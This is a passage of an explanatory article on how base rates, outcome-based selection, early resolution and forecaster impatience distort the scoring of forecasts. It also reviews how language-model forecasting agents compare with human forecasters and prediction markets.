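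Some published scores may not be comparable. Berghaus and colleagues noticed that CDiff's released code, when testing next-event forecasts, predicts only the last event in each record. They believe this is a bug and scored their own model on every event, but they copied the other models' scores from the CDiff paper. On Taobao, the copied scores for the RMSE of the next gap are all 0.52 or 0.53, while FIM-PP without further training, both evolved programs and the Hawkes process all score 0.13. The difference more likely comes from scoring different test events, since it seems unlikely that four such different methods are each four times better than every older neural model.

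All of these tests score predictions of the next one, five, 10 or 20 events, so they don't penalize a model for never predicting that activity will stop. The evolved programs also give single dates without probabilities, so a log score can't be used on them, and their CRPS would equal the absolute error.

A medical study includes people who never had the event, but changes how common they are. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2025), in *Prediction of Clinical Complication Onset using Neural Point Processes*, tested six neural models on intensive care records, with one dataset for each of six complications. The models predicted which of 34 types of abnormal reading or diagnosis would come next. They were right between 20% and 41% of the time, and no model was clearly best.

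For each complication, Weerasekara and colleagues dropped most of the patients who didn't have it, so that about half of those left did. Their source covers more than 200,000 admissions, and they found 4,945 patients with cardiac arrest, about 2.5%. At that rate, if a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flagged a group of patients, about 17% of them would have cardiac arrest, compared with 89% in the balanced data.

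## Which cases are asked about and when they are scored

Weerasekara and colleagues chose how common cardiac arrest would be in their test data. People who write forecasting questions make a similar choice about how common each outcome will be, often without noticing, and the date on which an analyst collects the answers can change the proportions again. Proper scoring rules don't correct for the choice of questions or the collection date.

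### Why most questions resolve "no"

A forecasting site *resolves* a question when it declares the answer. About 70% of the questions in Metaculus's main feed resolve "no", as did 67% of the yes/no questions in a tournament it ran for AI systems in early 2026.

The share is similar on Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if correct. The Protos news article *This bot only bets 'No' on Polymarket* reports that 73.3% of all resolved markets ended in "no", according to Polymarket's accuracy page.

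One reason is that people mostly ask whether something will change, and most things don't change within a few months. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* describes 1,499 questions that software wrote from news articles and company forecasts. When a large institution had announced something and the question was whether it would happen within three months, the answer was almost always "no", because governments and the EU take longer than that.

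The way a site counts questions may also raise the share that resolve "no". *Polymarket's Binary Markets Are Well-Calibrated. Here's What "92% Accuracy" Misses* explains that Polymarket gives each candidate in a contest such as the Super Bowl a separate contract. A contest with ten candidates therefore produces one "yes" and nine "no"s. If a site had five such contests and 50 ordinary questions, 70 of its 100 contracts would resolve "no" even if the ordinary questions split evenly.

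A longer window can raise or lower the share of "no"s. On the same question, it means fewer "no"s, as in the mailing. But people tend to give long windows to big changes, which are less likely to happen at all. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* found that people on Metaculus and another site, PredictionBook, overestimated the chance of "yes", and more so at longer horizons.

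Questions that developers write after the fact from news reports have a different problem, because the news mostly covers things that happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask in October. Developers can add altered versions of these questions with the opposite answer, but the wording may still give the answer away. In one such set, even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the yes/no questions right.

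Test designers can publish the share of questions that resolved "no" for each question type and time window. They can use the shares from earlier questions as a reference forecast, as long as question writers keep asking about the same sorts of things. Some "no" answers may be wrong, because any event missed by the agents resolving a question counts as a non-event. FutureSearch found that AI agents struggle to confirm that something did not happen, especially for obscure official decisions, where finding nothing online is weak evidence.

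### A base rate that is already in the price

In April 2026 Sterling Crispin, an artist and software engineer, published Nothing Ever Happens, a trading program based on the high share of Polymarket markets that resolve "no". It buys only "no" contracts, and only below a set price.

If the chance of "no" is q and the contract costs c, the average gain is q − c. With a 73.3% chance of "no", a buyer who pays 75 cents loses an average of 1.7 cents per contract. Crispin acknowledged that the program has to pay less than 73 cents in the long run, and set the limit at 65. At that price, the average gain is 8.3 cents.

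But the 73.3% is an average over all markets, and the program doesn't buy in all of them. Suppose there are 100 markets with accurate prices. A "no" contract costs 90 cents in 60 of them and 50 cents in the other 40. Then 54 of the first group and 20 of the second resolve "no", which makes 74% overall. The program buys only the 40 cheaper contracts, wins 20 of them and breaks even before fees. Those contracts are cheaper because traders think "yes" is more likely in those markets than in the other 60.

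The program can make money only where the price is wrong. Crispin looks for new markets priced near 50 cents, where traders may not yet have accounted for the base rate. That could work, but only if someone will sell "no" at that price. Anyone can also copy the program, because its code is public. According to the headline of Protos' article, Crispin keeps losing money.

Prices may be slightly wrong for distant deadlines. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, finds that prices on Polymarket and a rival market, Kalshi, are too close to 50%, more so when the deadline is far away. If "no" costs 90 cents when its true chance is 93%, the buyer gains 3.3% on average. But the money is tied up until the deadline, and if that is a year away, a savings account might pay as much.

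Polymarket also sells contracts on bundles of unlikely events, such as China invading Taiwan or Trump acquiring Greenland. In the 2026 edition, the market priced the chance that none would happen at 56%. This is consistent with the high share of "no" on single questions. If ten independent events each have a 5% chance, the chance that none happens is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%.

### Judging forecasts only after a disaster

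People often judge forecasts only after something terrible has happened, and a forecaster who is checked only then does best by always predicting disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with the 2009 earthquake that killed 309 people in and around L'Aquila, Italy. In 2012 a court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for not warning the public. Italy's Supreme Court upheld the scientists' acquittal in 2015.

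In this invented example, five of 100 cases end in a crisis. One forecaster gives each case the correct 5% chance of a crisis, and an alarmist gives each 90%. The table shows their Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Forecast | All 100 cases | Only the five crises |
|---|---|---|
| 5% every time | 0.048 | 0.903 |
| 90% every time | 0.770 | 0.010 |

The alarmist is far worse overall but looks almost perfect to anyone who looks only at the crises.

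The same thing happens in a milder form if people pay some attention to quiet cases but more to crises. If a crisis counts w times as much as a quiet case, a forecaster who believes the chance is q and states p expects a penalty of

wq(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is smallest at

p = wq ÷ (wq + 1 − q).

If q is 5% and crises count ten times as much as other cases, the forecast with the best expected score is 34%. If only crises count, it is 100%. Lerch and colleagues explain that multiplying any proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper.

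They also simulated the problem with forecasts of a quantity. One forecaster knows everything that anyone can know in advance, and an "extremist" adds 2.5 to each of that forecaster's predictions. Over all cases, the extremist's mean squared error is 6.96, against 0.67 for the first forecaster. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist has the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. When the available information predicts outcomes well enough, the first forecaster has the lower error even on these extreme cases.

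Real economic forecasts show a similar oddity. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of American inflation from 1985 to 2011. When they scored only the roughly 10% of quarters with the highest inflation, all four appeared to predict inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter.

Checking forecasts only after certain outcomes can bias the evaluation, even if nobody intends it. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday, leading the manager to ask whether the forecast was any good. If managers ask only on such days, the forecasts will look too low even if they are right on average.

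The main remedy is to score every case. An analyst can safely group cases by forecast, such as all the days with a 30% forecast, but not by outcome. Scoring every case requires a record of forecasts for uneventful days, which often doesn't exist when a newspaper reviews experts' performance after a crisis.

Analysts who care most about extreme outcomes can also use a version of the CRPS that adds up errors only beyond a chosen threshold, whatever the outcome. This score is still proper, but in Lerch and colleagues' simulations it was often no better than the ordinary scores at detecting the better forecaster. If nothing beyond the threshold happens during the test, the best score goes to the forecaster who gave such events the lowest probability, who may not be the better one if the test is short and the event rare.

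### Questions that resolve early

Many questions ask whether something will happen by a deadline. These can resolve "yes" on any day before the deadline, but usually can't resolve "no" until it arrives. Suppose a site opens 100 questions with one-year deadlines, and 30 of the events happen, evenly spread over the year. The last two columns of the table give the Brier scores on the resolved questions for a forecaster who correctly gives each event a 30% chance and for one who gives each event a 90% chance.

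| Months since opening | Resolved | Share "yes" | 30% every time | 90% every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 or 8 | 100% | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 15 | 100% | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 12 | 100 | 30% | 0.21 | 0.57 |

The wrong forecaster leads the rankings until the last day.

On a real site, questions open at different times, which makes the effect smaller and harder to see. If the site opens 100 such questions every quarter for two years, 545 of the 800 will have resolved by the end. Of those, 195 will have resolved "yes", which is 36% instead of 30%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would therefore seem to underestimate the chance of events by about six percentage points.

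Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, measured the effect on Metaculus using 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 events that had resolved by August 2024. Only 35 of the events were scheduled to resolve after August 2024. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they did in 2021. Including these 35 events raised the observed frequency of events for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points. Metaculus adjusts for this in its public track record.

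The bias can also make forecasters look too cautious about new technology. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* covers 41 questions about when something would happen in AI. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than forecasters expected. This is weak evidence that AI was moving faster than forecast, because events that come later than expected are still missing from the resolved questions. The paper therefore uses all 41 questions to see how many the forecasters would have expected to resolve by then. Of the four questions they had given a 25% to 50% chance of resolving, one had resolved.

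#### What early resolution does to AI tests and training

A language model can sometimes work out the answer to a question from the fact that it was resolved before its deadline. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test in 2025 that includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could be resolved by 2025 only if she had died, which makes the answer "no". At least 3.8% of the questions in one benchmark had resolved early in this way, including one on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In another benchmark, at least 10% had.

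Training on resolved questions can teach a model the same shortcut. In the two-year example, every resolved question with a deadline still to come has the answer "yes". A model trained on those questions could learn that distant deadlines mean "yes", and would then overestimate the chance of distant events when forecasting the real future.

Researchers often choose only questions that have already resolved. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), for example, used Metaculus questions with resolution dates between January 2019 and December 2025. A question with a 2030 deadline could be in such a sample only if it resolved early.

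Lehmann and Paleka et al. both recommend keeping only questions whose deadline has passed, whatever the answer. This discards some good data and favours short windows. If a model's training data ended four months ago, only questions with windows of up to four months can test it on events it has not seen.

Waiting for very long windows to end is impractical. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published the chances of large earthquakes in California over the next 30 years, a window that ends in 2038. In 2019 an earthquake of magnitude 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, where the forecast gave less than a 10% chance of one above 6.7. To compare such forecasts with the earthquakes up to 2019, an analyst would have to assume that the risk is constant over time, so that a 10% chance over 30 years corresponds to about 4% over the first 11.

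Lehmann therefore prefers forecasts that give a probability for each year, so that an analyst can score the years that have passed without waiting for the rest. The questions that ForecastBench builds from data series work in a similar way. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that they are scored on fixed dates, starting at 7, 30 and 90 days, which means a "yes" can't be recorded before a "no". In its sample of 200 such questions, 35% of the answers were "yes".

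### When forecasters want their reward sooner

Removing questions with future deadlines corrects the analyst's sample, but forecasters may already have adjusted their answers to the way the site rewards them. Hoga and Lehmann illustrate this with a best-of-three series in which Alice has won the first match against Bob. If each remaining match is a coin toss, she has a 50% chance of winning the series in match 2 and a 25% chance of winning it in match 3, so her true chance is 75%.

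A forecaster receives a reward, reduced by her Brier score, as soon as the series ends. She is impatient, so anything she gains or loses after match 2 matters 1 + r times as much to her as after match 3. If she states p, her expected penalty is

0.5(1 + r)(1 − p)² + 0.25(1 − p)² + 0.25p².

The first term is for a win by Alice in match 2, the second for a win by Alice in match 3 and the third for a win by Bob. The penalty is smallest at

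p = (0.75 + 0.5r) ÷ (1 + 0.5r).

If r is 0, she does best by stating her true belief, 75%. If r is 0.1, she should say 76%, and if r is 0.5, she should say 80%. This is the formula from the forecaster's dilemma, with a win by Alice counting more than a win by Bob because it can come sooner. If the question is whether Bob will win, the bias is downward, and with r at 0.5 she should say 20% instead of 25%.

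Hoga and Lehmann's theorem extends this to forecasts of when an event will happen. It assumes that the forecaster is rewarded according to the CRPS when the event happens or the window closes. An impatient forecaster then does best by overstating, or at least never understating, the chance that the event will have happened by any given date. This holds for any form of impatience, as long as later rewards never count for more than earlier ones. In the extreme, she does best to put all the probability on the earliest possible date.

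This matters more when the forecaster is more impatient. Suppose an event is certain to happen within a year and is equally likely on any day, so the true chance that it happens by mid-year is 50%. If she values a reward a year away at 90% of the same reward today, she should say 51%. If she values it at 37%, she should say 62%.

#### The evidence from Metaculus

Metaculus awards points soon after a question resolves, so forecasters can get them early when an unscheduled event happens before the deadline. Hoga and Lehmann sorted the site's yes/no questions by hand and compared 775 questions about scheduled events, such as elections, with 798 about unscheduled events, which could happen before the deadline but could not be ruled out until then. They kept only questions whose answer was certain to be known by August 2024, which removes the bias from early resolution.

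Among events that forecasters gave a 25% chance, 23.2% of the scheduled ones happened, but only 17.1% of the unscheduled ones. The gap is larger for likely events. Hoga and Lehmann estimate that unscheduled events that happened 70% of the time received an average forecast of 79%.

Many scheduled questions are about elections, while many unscheduled ones are about technology, business or war. But the gap between the two groups hardly changed when Hoga and Lehmann balanced the topics and compared each of 202 forecasters' performance on both kinds of question. The gap seems to be real, though its cause is less certain.

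Alternatively, people may find it easy to imagine something happening and forget how often it doesn't. Averaged over questions, forecasts were 38% for scheduled events and 37% for unscheduled ones, but only 31% of the scheduled events and 26% of the unscheduled ones happened. Forecasters may not have noticed that unscheduled events happen less often.

Hoga and Lehmann's main reply uses 197 questions about events that could be ruled out early but could not happen early, such as a team winning a tournament. Impatience should make these forecasts too low, while a general leaning towards "yes" should make them too high. The forecasts were lower than those for scheduled events, which is consistent with impatience. But the pattern was less clear than in the main group, and most of the questions were about competitions, so this is only moderate evidence.

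Another possibility is that forecasters fail to lower their estimates enough as time passes and nothing happens, which would push forecasts in the same two directions as impatience. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because the gap was about as large when Hoga and Lehmann used only each person's first forecast on a question. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* also found little sign of delay in the site's combined forecast, with slight momentum over one day and none over two.

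The size of the gap is harder to explain by impatience alone. At the 25% point, "yes" would have to count about 1.5 times as much as "no" to produce the gap. The average forecast looked 227 days ahead, so if events are evenly spread, a "yes" is scored only about 113 days sooner than a "no". Forecasters would therefore have to value points a year away less than a third as much as points today. People may be that impatient about points on a website, but the data don't measure this. Hoga and Lehmann think their figures understate the effect of impatience, partly because people like to be honest even when it lowers their reward. An experiment that changed only the date of the reward would help to show how much of the gap impatience explains.

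They discuss four remedies:

- The organiser can pay more for later rewards, but would need to know how impatient each forecaster is.
- The organiser can ask whether the event will have happened by a fixed date, and pay only then. Hoga and Lehmann prefer this option because it is simple, although people may lose interest in a reward that is many years away. It also can't stop a pundit from gaining a reputation early.
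- The organiser can offer no reward, which also removes the reason to make an effort.
- An analyst can adjust the forecasts afterwards, but would need to know how much each forecaster distorts them.

#### Could an AI system show the same bias?

An AI system could overstate the chance of early events even if it is indifferent to delay. Paleka and colleagues note that human forecasts from public sites can end up in a model's training data or search results, so a model may copy human impatience. Training on questions that resolved early has a similar effect, because answers that arrive after the data end don't affect training, just as they wouldn't matter to an extremely impatient forecaster.

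Models can also lean towards one answer in general. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested this with science questions and versions altered to reverse the correct answer. One model got 93% of the originals right but only 9% of the altered versions, because it nearly always answered "yes". OpenAI's GPT-OSS leaned towards "no" and got 18% of the originals and 78% of the altered versions right. After correction for these leanings, the two models scored 45% and 52% respectively, compared with 50% for guessing. Some models also favour particular dates. Many of LLaMA 3.3's date forecasts fell around mid-2025, which would look like skill in a test where most events happened around then.

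Asking both whether an event will happen and whether it won't can separate some of these causes. A model that leans towards "yes" will give probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Impatience would raise the probability of an event that can happen early and lower the probability that it won't happen. Copying impatient people or training on early answers would have the same effect, so a researcher would have to know what the model was trained on to tell these three causes apart.

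### Choosing cases before the outcomes are known

Test designers can avoid several of these problems by drawing cases at random from the risk set before anyone knows the outcomes, and scoring every case at its deadline. In the mailing, the organisation could draw 200 of the 755 people still silent on the fourth morning and ask the predictor whether each will reply by the end of the week. About 15 will reply, and each of the other 185 counts just as much. This also works for bills before a parliament or companies in debt, because someone can list them in advance, but not for surprises that nobody would have thought to list.

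Analysts can also sample the risk set afterwards to save work. For each reply on day 4, they could compare the person who replied with five people drawn at random from those who had not yet replied at that moment. In a Cox model, these small groups can replace the full risk set, and the estimated hazard ratios remain valid. Drawing the five only from the 700 people who never replied would leave out people who were silent on day 4 but replied later. The comparison group would then be unusually unresponsive, and differences between repliers and others would look too large.

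Because a random sample contains too few rare events, King and Zeng recommend keeping all the events and a small random share of the non-events, then correcting for the imbalance. In their data on wars, an analyst could keep all 1,042 observations at war and 1,042 of the 302,772 at peace, so that half the sample is at war. To correct a model's forecast, the analyst multiplies its odds by

[τ ÷ (1 − τ)] ÷ [s ÷ (1 − s)],

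where τ is the true share of events and s is their share in the sample. Here the factor is 1,042 ÷ 302,772, or 0.0034. A forecast of 50% becomes 0.34%, and a forecast of 90%, which has odds of 9, becomes 3%.

When scoring forecasts, the analyst can instead give each sampled peaceful case a weight of 291, the number of peaceful cases it represents. Both corrections need an accurate figure for the true share of events in the same population and time window. The sampled non-events must also be chosen at random, and the questions that resolve "no" on a forecasting site usually aren't.

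A small sample of non-events also gives a poor estimate of false alarms. Suppose a model identifies all 1,042 wars and raises no false alarms among the 1,042 sampled peaceful cases. Its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.29%, or roughly 870 false alarms in the full data, so anywhere from about 54% to 100% of its alarms could be correct. With 20,000 peaceful cases and still no false alarms, the upper limit would fall to about 45 false alarms, and at least 96% of the alarms would be correct.

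## Language models on questions with a deadline

In 2026 the best AI systems became roughly as accurate as the best human forecasters on dated questions. In July the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench benchmark, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It found that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting. The top system on the benchmark, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. A test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a one-sided p-value of 0.41. The values for the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these is low enough to rule out a tie.

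The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, adds that the superforecasters worked under severe time pressure and without teams, and that developers now know which data series half the questions come from.

Metaculus's tournament series for AI systems, FutureEval, avoids this problem because people and programs answer the same questions in the same week. Each season a team of ten professional forecasters, the Pros, faces a team of the ten programs ("bots") that did best on other questions. On a yes/no question, the bot team's score is

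100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability),

where both probabilities are those given to what happened. A negative score means that the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
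| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The summer gap is tiny, as if the Pros had given the actual outcome a probability of 60.2% where the bots gave it 60%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the gap, from which the interval in the last row follows. That interval is wider than the spring one, which came from 99 questions, so either team could still be several points better. The improvement since spring is not significant either (p = 0.784).

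The best individual people still have an edge over the bots. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported in August that in another contest, the Summer Metaculus Cup, AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville works with a company that enters such contests.

### What a tie with people leaves open

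Much of this success has little to do with when people act. Half of ForecastBench's score comes from questions about data series, such as share prices and temperatures, on fixed dates. The other half comes from questions on forecasting and betting sites, but Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the institute's examples of these include whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Of the 99 questions in FutureEval's spring contest between Pros and bots, 27 asked for a number, 9 offered several options, and 63 were yes/no questions. Only some of the yes/no questions were about unscheduled human actions.

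Models may also copy market forecasts. When GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, was shown the market's forecasts, its own forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with them, and it submitted exactly the market's figure on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment says nobody has examined whether today's top systems also rely on market prices. A market price already accounts for the time left and the fact that nothing has happened so far, so a system that copies it will look good at timing without having any skill at it.

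A tie could also mean that people and programs share a weakness. Hoga and Lehmann found that human forecasters on Metaculus overstate the chance of unscheduled events. A program with the same bias would match them and still underestimate the chance that nothing happens.

### Skill compared with the base rate

In September 2026, Li and colleagues compared language models with the base rate on 3,000 resolved yes/no questions from Polymarket. The models saw only the question, with no search results and no market price. The table covers the half of the questions that resolved after June 2025, which left between 1,152 and 1,502 questions for each model. The last column gives each model's skill relative to the base rate.

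| Model | Brier score | Base rate's score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.216 | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.216 | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.217 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.216 | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.216 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | 0.216 | −8% |

All four Claude models beat the base rate by a small but statistically significant margin. The newer ones were no better than the older ones, and Opus 4.6 was significantly worse than Opus 4.1.

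Memory probably didn't inflate these scores much, although three of the four Claude models have training data that extend past June 2025. Opus 4.1, whose data end in March 2025, did best, and none of the Claude models did better on questions that had resolved before 2025. The larger limits are that the models couldn't search and that stronger models have since replaced them.

Search seems to matter a lot. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, tested Opus 4.6 as an agent that could search a stored copy of the web from before the events. It scored 0.131 on 1,417 questions. The published components of that score imply that forecasting the base rate alone would have scored about 0.198, so the agent's skill was about 34%. Their best system reached about 40%. Li and colleagues used different questions, which may explain part of the difference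 in results.

In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts made with and without news on the same questions. They used a version of the Brier score that sums the squared errors over all possible answers, so it runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.763 from the question alone, hardly better than the 0.771 for giving every answer the same probability. When it could read news articles from before the forecast date, it scored 0.638. On these questions, almost all of the model's advantage over equal probabilities came from the news.

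### The deadline test

Testing whether a forecaster understands timing requires at least two forecasts of the same event with different deadlines. Suppose that on 1 January a model gives a 20% chance that a minister will resign by the end of June and a 30% chance by the end of December. These forecasts imply an 80% chance that the minister won't have resigned by the end of June, and a 10% chance of a resignation in the second half of the year. If June passes without a resignation, the December forecast should therefore drop to 10 ÷ 80, or 12.5%.

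The two January forecasts imply a falling hazard, since the minister has a 20% chance of resigning in the first half of the year and, if still in office, a 12.5% chance in the second. In the table, the June forecast stays at 20% and the December forecast varies.

| Forecast for December, made in January | Implied hazard | Correct forecast in July, if nothing has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Impossible | |
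| 30% | Falls | 12.5% |
| 36% | Constant | 20% |
| 50% | Rises | 37.5% |

The first row fails immediately, because anything that happens by June has also happened by December. To test the other rows, a researcher has to ask the model again in July. Suppose the model forecasts a 20% chance by June and a 30% chance by December on each of 100 questions, and these forecasts are accurate on average. Then 20 of the events happen by June, and ten of the remaining 80 happen by December. If the model still forecasts 30% in July, its forecasts imply that 24 of those 80 events will happen instead of ten.

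A model can fail the January check just because its answers vary. Liptay and colleagues ran the same agent eight times on 200 hard questions and found that its forecasts for a question typically had a standard deviation of about 0.08. If a model's forecasts average 20% for June and 30% for December, and both vary that much independently, the June forecast will be higher about one time in five. Averaging eight runs for each deadline reduces this to less than 1%.

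In July, the researcher also has to consider whether the model would have heard about the event. A minister's resignation makes the news, but many official acts don't. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, report that for this reason their AI agents wrongly answered a question about additions to a US sanctions list, even after the deadline. If a search misses a fifth of the events that have happened, then finding nothing in July leaves the chance of "yes" by December at

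(0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 17%,

instead of 12.5%.

#### Do models pass it?

The main contests don't test how models update their forecasts as a deadline approaches. Li and colleagues asked for one forecast per question, and FutureEval's bots have an hour and a half to answer each question before it closes. Good Judgment notes that ForecastBench doesn't measure how forecasters update as information arrives.

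Other tests come closer to showing whether models respond correctly to silence, but none of them shows it. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that checks whether a model's probabilities for related questions fit together. A model fails, for example, if it gives both main parties a 60% chance of winning the same US presidential election. Checking that a later deadline never gets a lower probability than an earlier one is a test of the same kind. Ye and colleagues asked for 797 forecasts of 230 events, made on several dates for each event, and scored them all. This penalises a model for not lowering its forecasts on quiet questions, but the scores don't show how far the forecasts fell.

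There is clearer evidence that models lean towards "yes". On Bosse and colleagues' 1,499 questions, 29% of the answers were "yes", but the average forecast was between 37% and 42%, depending on the model. All the models could draw on web research, so ignorance of the news doesn't explain the gap. A model with no sense of how slowly things happen would err in the same direction if it answered one of these questions at random dates, but the averages can't show that this is the cause.

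Liptay and colleagues found that the leading agents, like human forecasters on Metaculus, overestimate how often events happen. Their own best system had almost none of this bias, and part of its method was to correct forecasts using past errors. Such a correction is an easy way to reduce a general bias, but it can't fix a model whose forecasts are accurate for a June deadline but wrong for a December one.

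### How agents take account of time

Current agents get much of their approach to time from written instructions. The bots that Metaculus runs all use one prompt, which has them state how much time is left and the outcome if nothing changes, then describe one way the answer could be "yes" and one way it could be "no". It also has them give extra weight to the status quo.

Ye and colleagues' agent, AlphaBet, has more detailed instructions. It starts with how often such events happen, searches for news from before the forecast date, and then adjusts. It can also run short programs, and the instructions suggest a formula for the chance of an event in the time remaining:

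1 − exp(−kt/n),

where the event has happened k times in n years and t years are left. If a union has called four national strikes in ten years, the chance of one in the next six months is 1 − exp(−0.2), or 18%. With three months left it is about 10%.

The formula assumes a constant hazard, so its forecasts after a silence are too high if the hazard falls, as it does in the mailing. It also gives a strike the same probability the week after a settlement as in the middle of a dispute. If the event has never happened, k and the forecast are both 0. Adding one imaginary strike to a ten-year record with none would give a forecast of about 5% for the next six months.

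The agent can correct for these things if it finds the right news and interprets it well, but instructions only sometimes help it do so. In Liptay and colleagues' tests, Opus 4.6 scored 0.131 with both a one-paragraph prompt and a long prompt full of forecasting advice. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, using research that someone else had gathered, improved from 0.141 to 0.129 with the longer prompt.

#### Plans, threats and headlines

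News can mislead forecasters about timing because much of it reports what people say they will do. For example, FutureSearch found that big institutions almost never carry out an announced plan within three months. Bosse and colleagues mention questions about whether Canada Post and its union would ratify agreements by a given date, and about deadlines for EU policies. Most of these plans may go ahead eventually, so a forecaster who is right about the intention can still get the date wrong.

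Adding news can make a forecast worse. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested four older models on 150 questions, with and without news. Without news, one model correctly predicted that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. It changed its answer after reading headlines that such a rise was likely. News helped most of the models on finance and sport and hurt on entertainment, but these differences are uncertain because each topic had only 25 questions.

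Stronger agents make subtler versions of the same mistake. Liptay and colleagues had expert forecasters examine 130 of the Opus 4.6 agent's worst forecasts. The experts thought most were reasonable given what the agent could know, but found serious errors of judgement in 24.

One of these was about a strike by Nigerian university lecturers. Their union had started a two-week warning strike just before the question's window opened, and its president said the next stage would be total, with "no going back". The agent put the chance of a new strike of at least a week by the end of December at 72%. The president had also said that the union would meet first to decide, which the agent read but left out of its final reasoning. The union suspended the strike within days and signed an agreement in December. Liptay and colleagues' best system, which took into account that the union usually gives the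 government a few weeks' grace, had put the chance at 30%.

The opposite error also occurs. A Brazilian bill on recycling and reuse had been on the agenda repeatedly in 2025 without a vote, and the agent gave it a 30% chance of passing the lower house by the end of the year. It passed on 29 October, 12 days before Brazil hosted the UN climate summit. The summit gave the government a reason to act by a particular date, but the agent had never searched for it. A history of delays is good evidence until something changes the chance of action in a given period, and a forecaster who looks only at past delays will miss the change.

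### Accuracy as the deadline approaches

Forecasting usually gets easier as the deadline nears, so it is useful to compare forecasters at the same moment. Yang and colleagues' benchmark, Prophet Arena, takes its questions from prediction markets and asks each model for forecasts at several scheduled times. It covers 1,367 events with a total of 72,136 yes/no contracts. Yang and colleagues found that models took in new information more slowly than the markets did when the outcome was near.

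This could happen for two reasons. A model may be slow to respond to news that nearly settles the question, or it may lower its forecast too slowly when there is no news. For an unscheduled event, the correct probability falls towards zero as the last days pass without news, so the second problem would be clearest near the deadline. The overall finding doesn't separate the two causes.

Polymarket's crowd also forecast better than AlphaBet, in a test where half the forecasts were for events that closed within about six days. On average, the crowd gave the actual outcome a probability about 1.5 times as high. This may be partly because AlphaBet could search only an archive of English-language news, while traders could look anywhere.

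Training can improve forecasts made further ahead. Ye and colleagues trained one version of the agent on one forecast date for each of 1,028 events. They trained another on several dates per event, 3,965 in all, and scored each forecast against the final outcome. The table shows how much lower the second version's error was on new events.

| Time until the event closed | Reduction in Brier score |
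|---|---|
| More than 14 days | 0.072 |
| 7 to 14 days | 0.051 |
| 3 to 7 days | 0.035 |
| Less than 3 days | 0.017 |

The second version saw the same event with a lot of time left and with little, which a forecaster needs in order to learn how a deadline affects a probability. But it also had more examples to learn from, and Ye and colleagues didn't test the two explanations separately. Letting the agent keep notes from one date to the next did not help. The version with notes scored 0.630, and the one that started afresh each time scored 0.626. As Ye and colleagues suggest, this is probably because the training never rewarded a note for improving a later forecast.

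### From public events to private behaviour

If AI systems forecast public events as well as the best people do, they might also be good at forecasting what one customer, patient or colleague will do. Many dated questions are already about human decisions, such as whether a union will strike or a parliament will vote, and the method for answering them looks general. A forecaster finds out how often people in this position act, then adjusts for the time left and anything unusual about the case. There is some evidence that the skill transfers, at least between sets of public questions. AlphaBet was trained only on Polymarket events, yet its error on a separate benchmark, FutureX, fell from 0.612 to 0.528.

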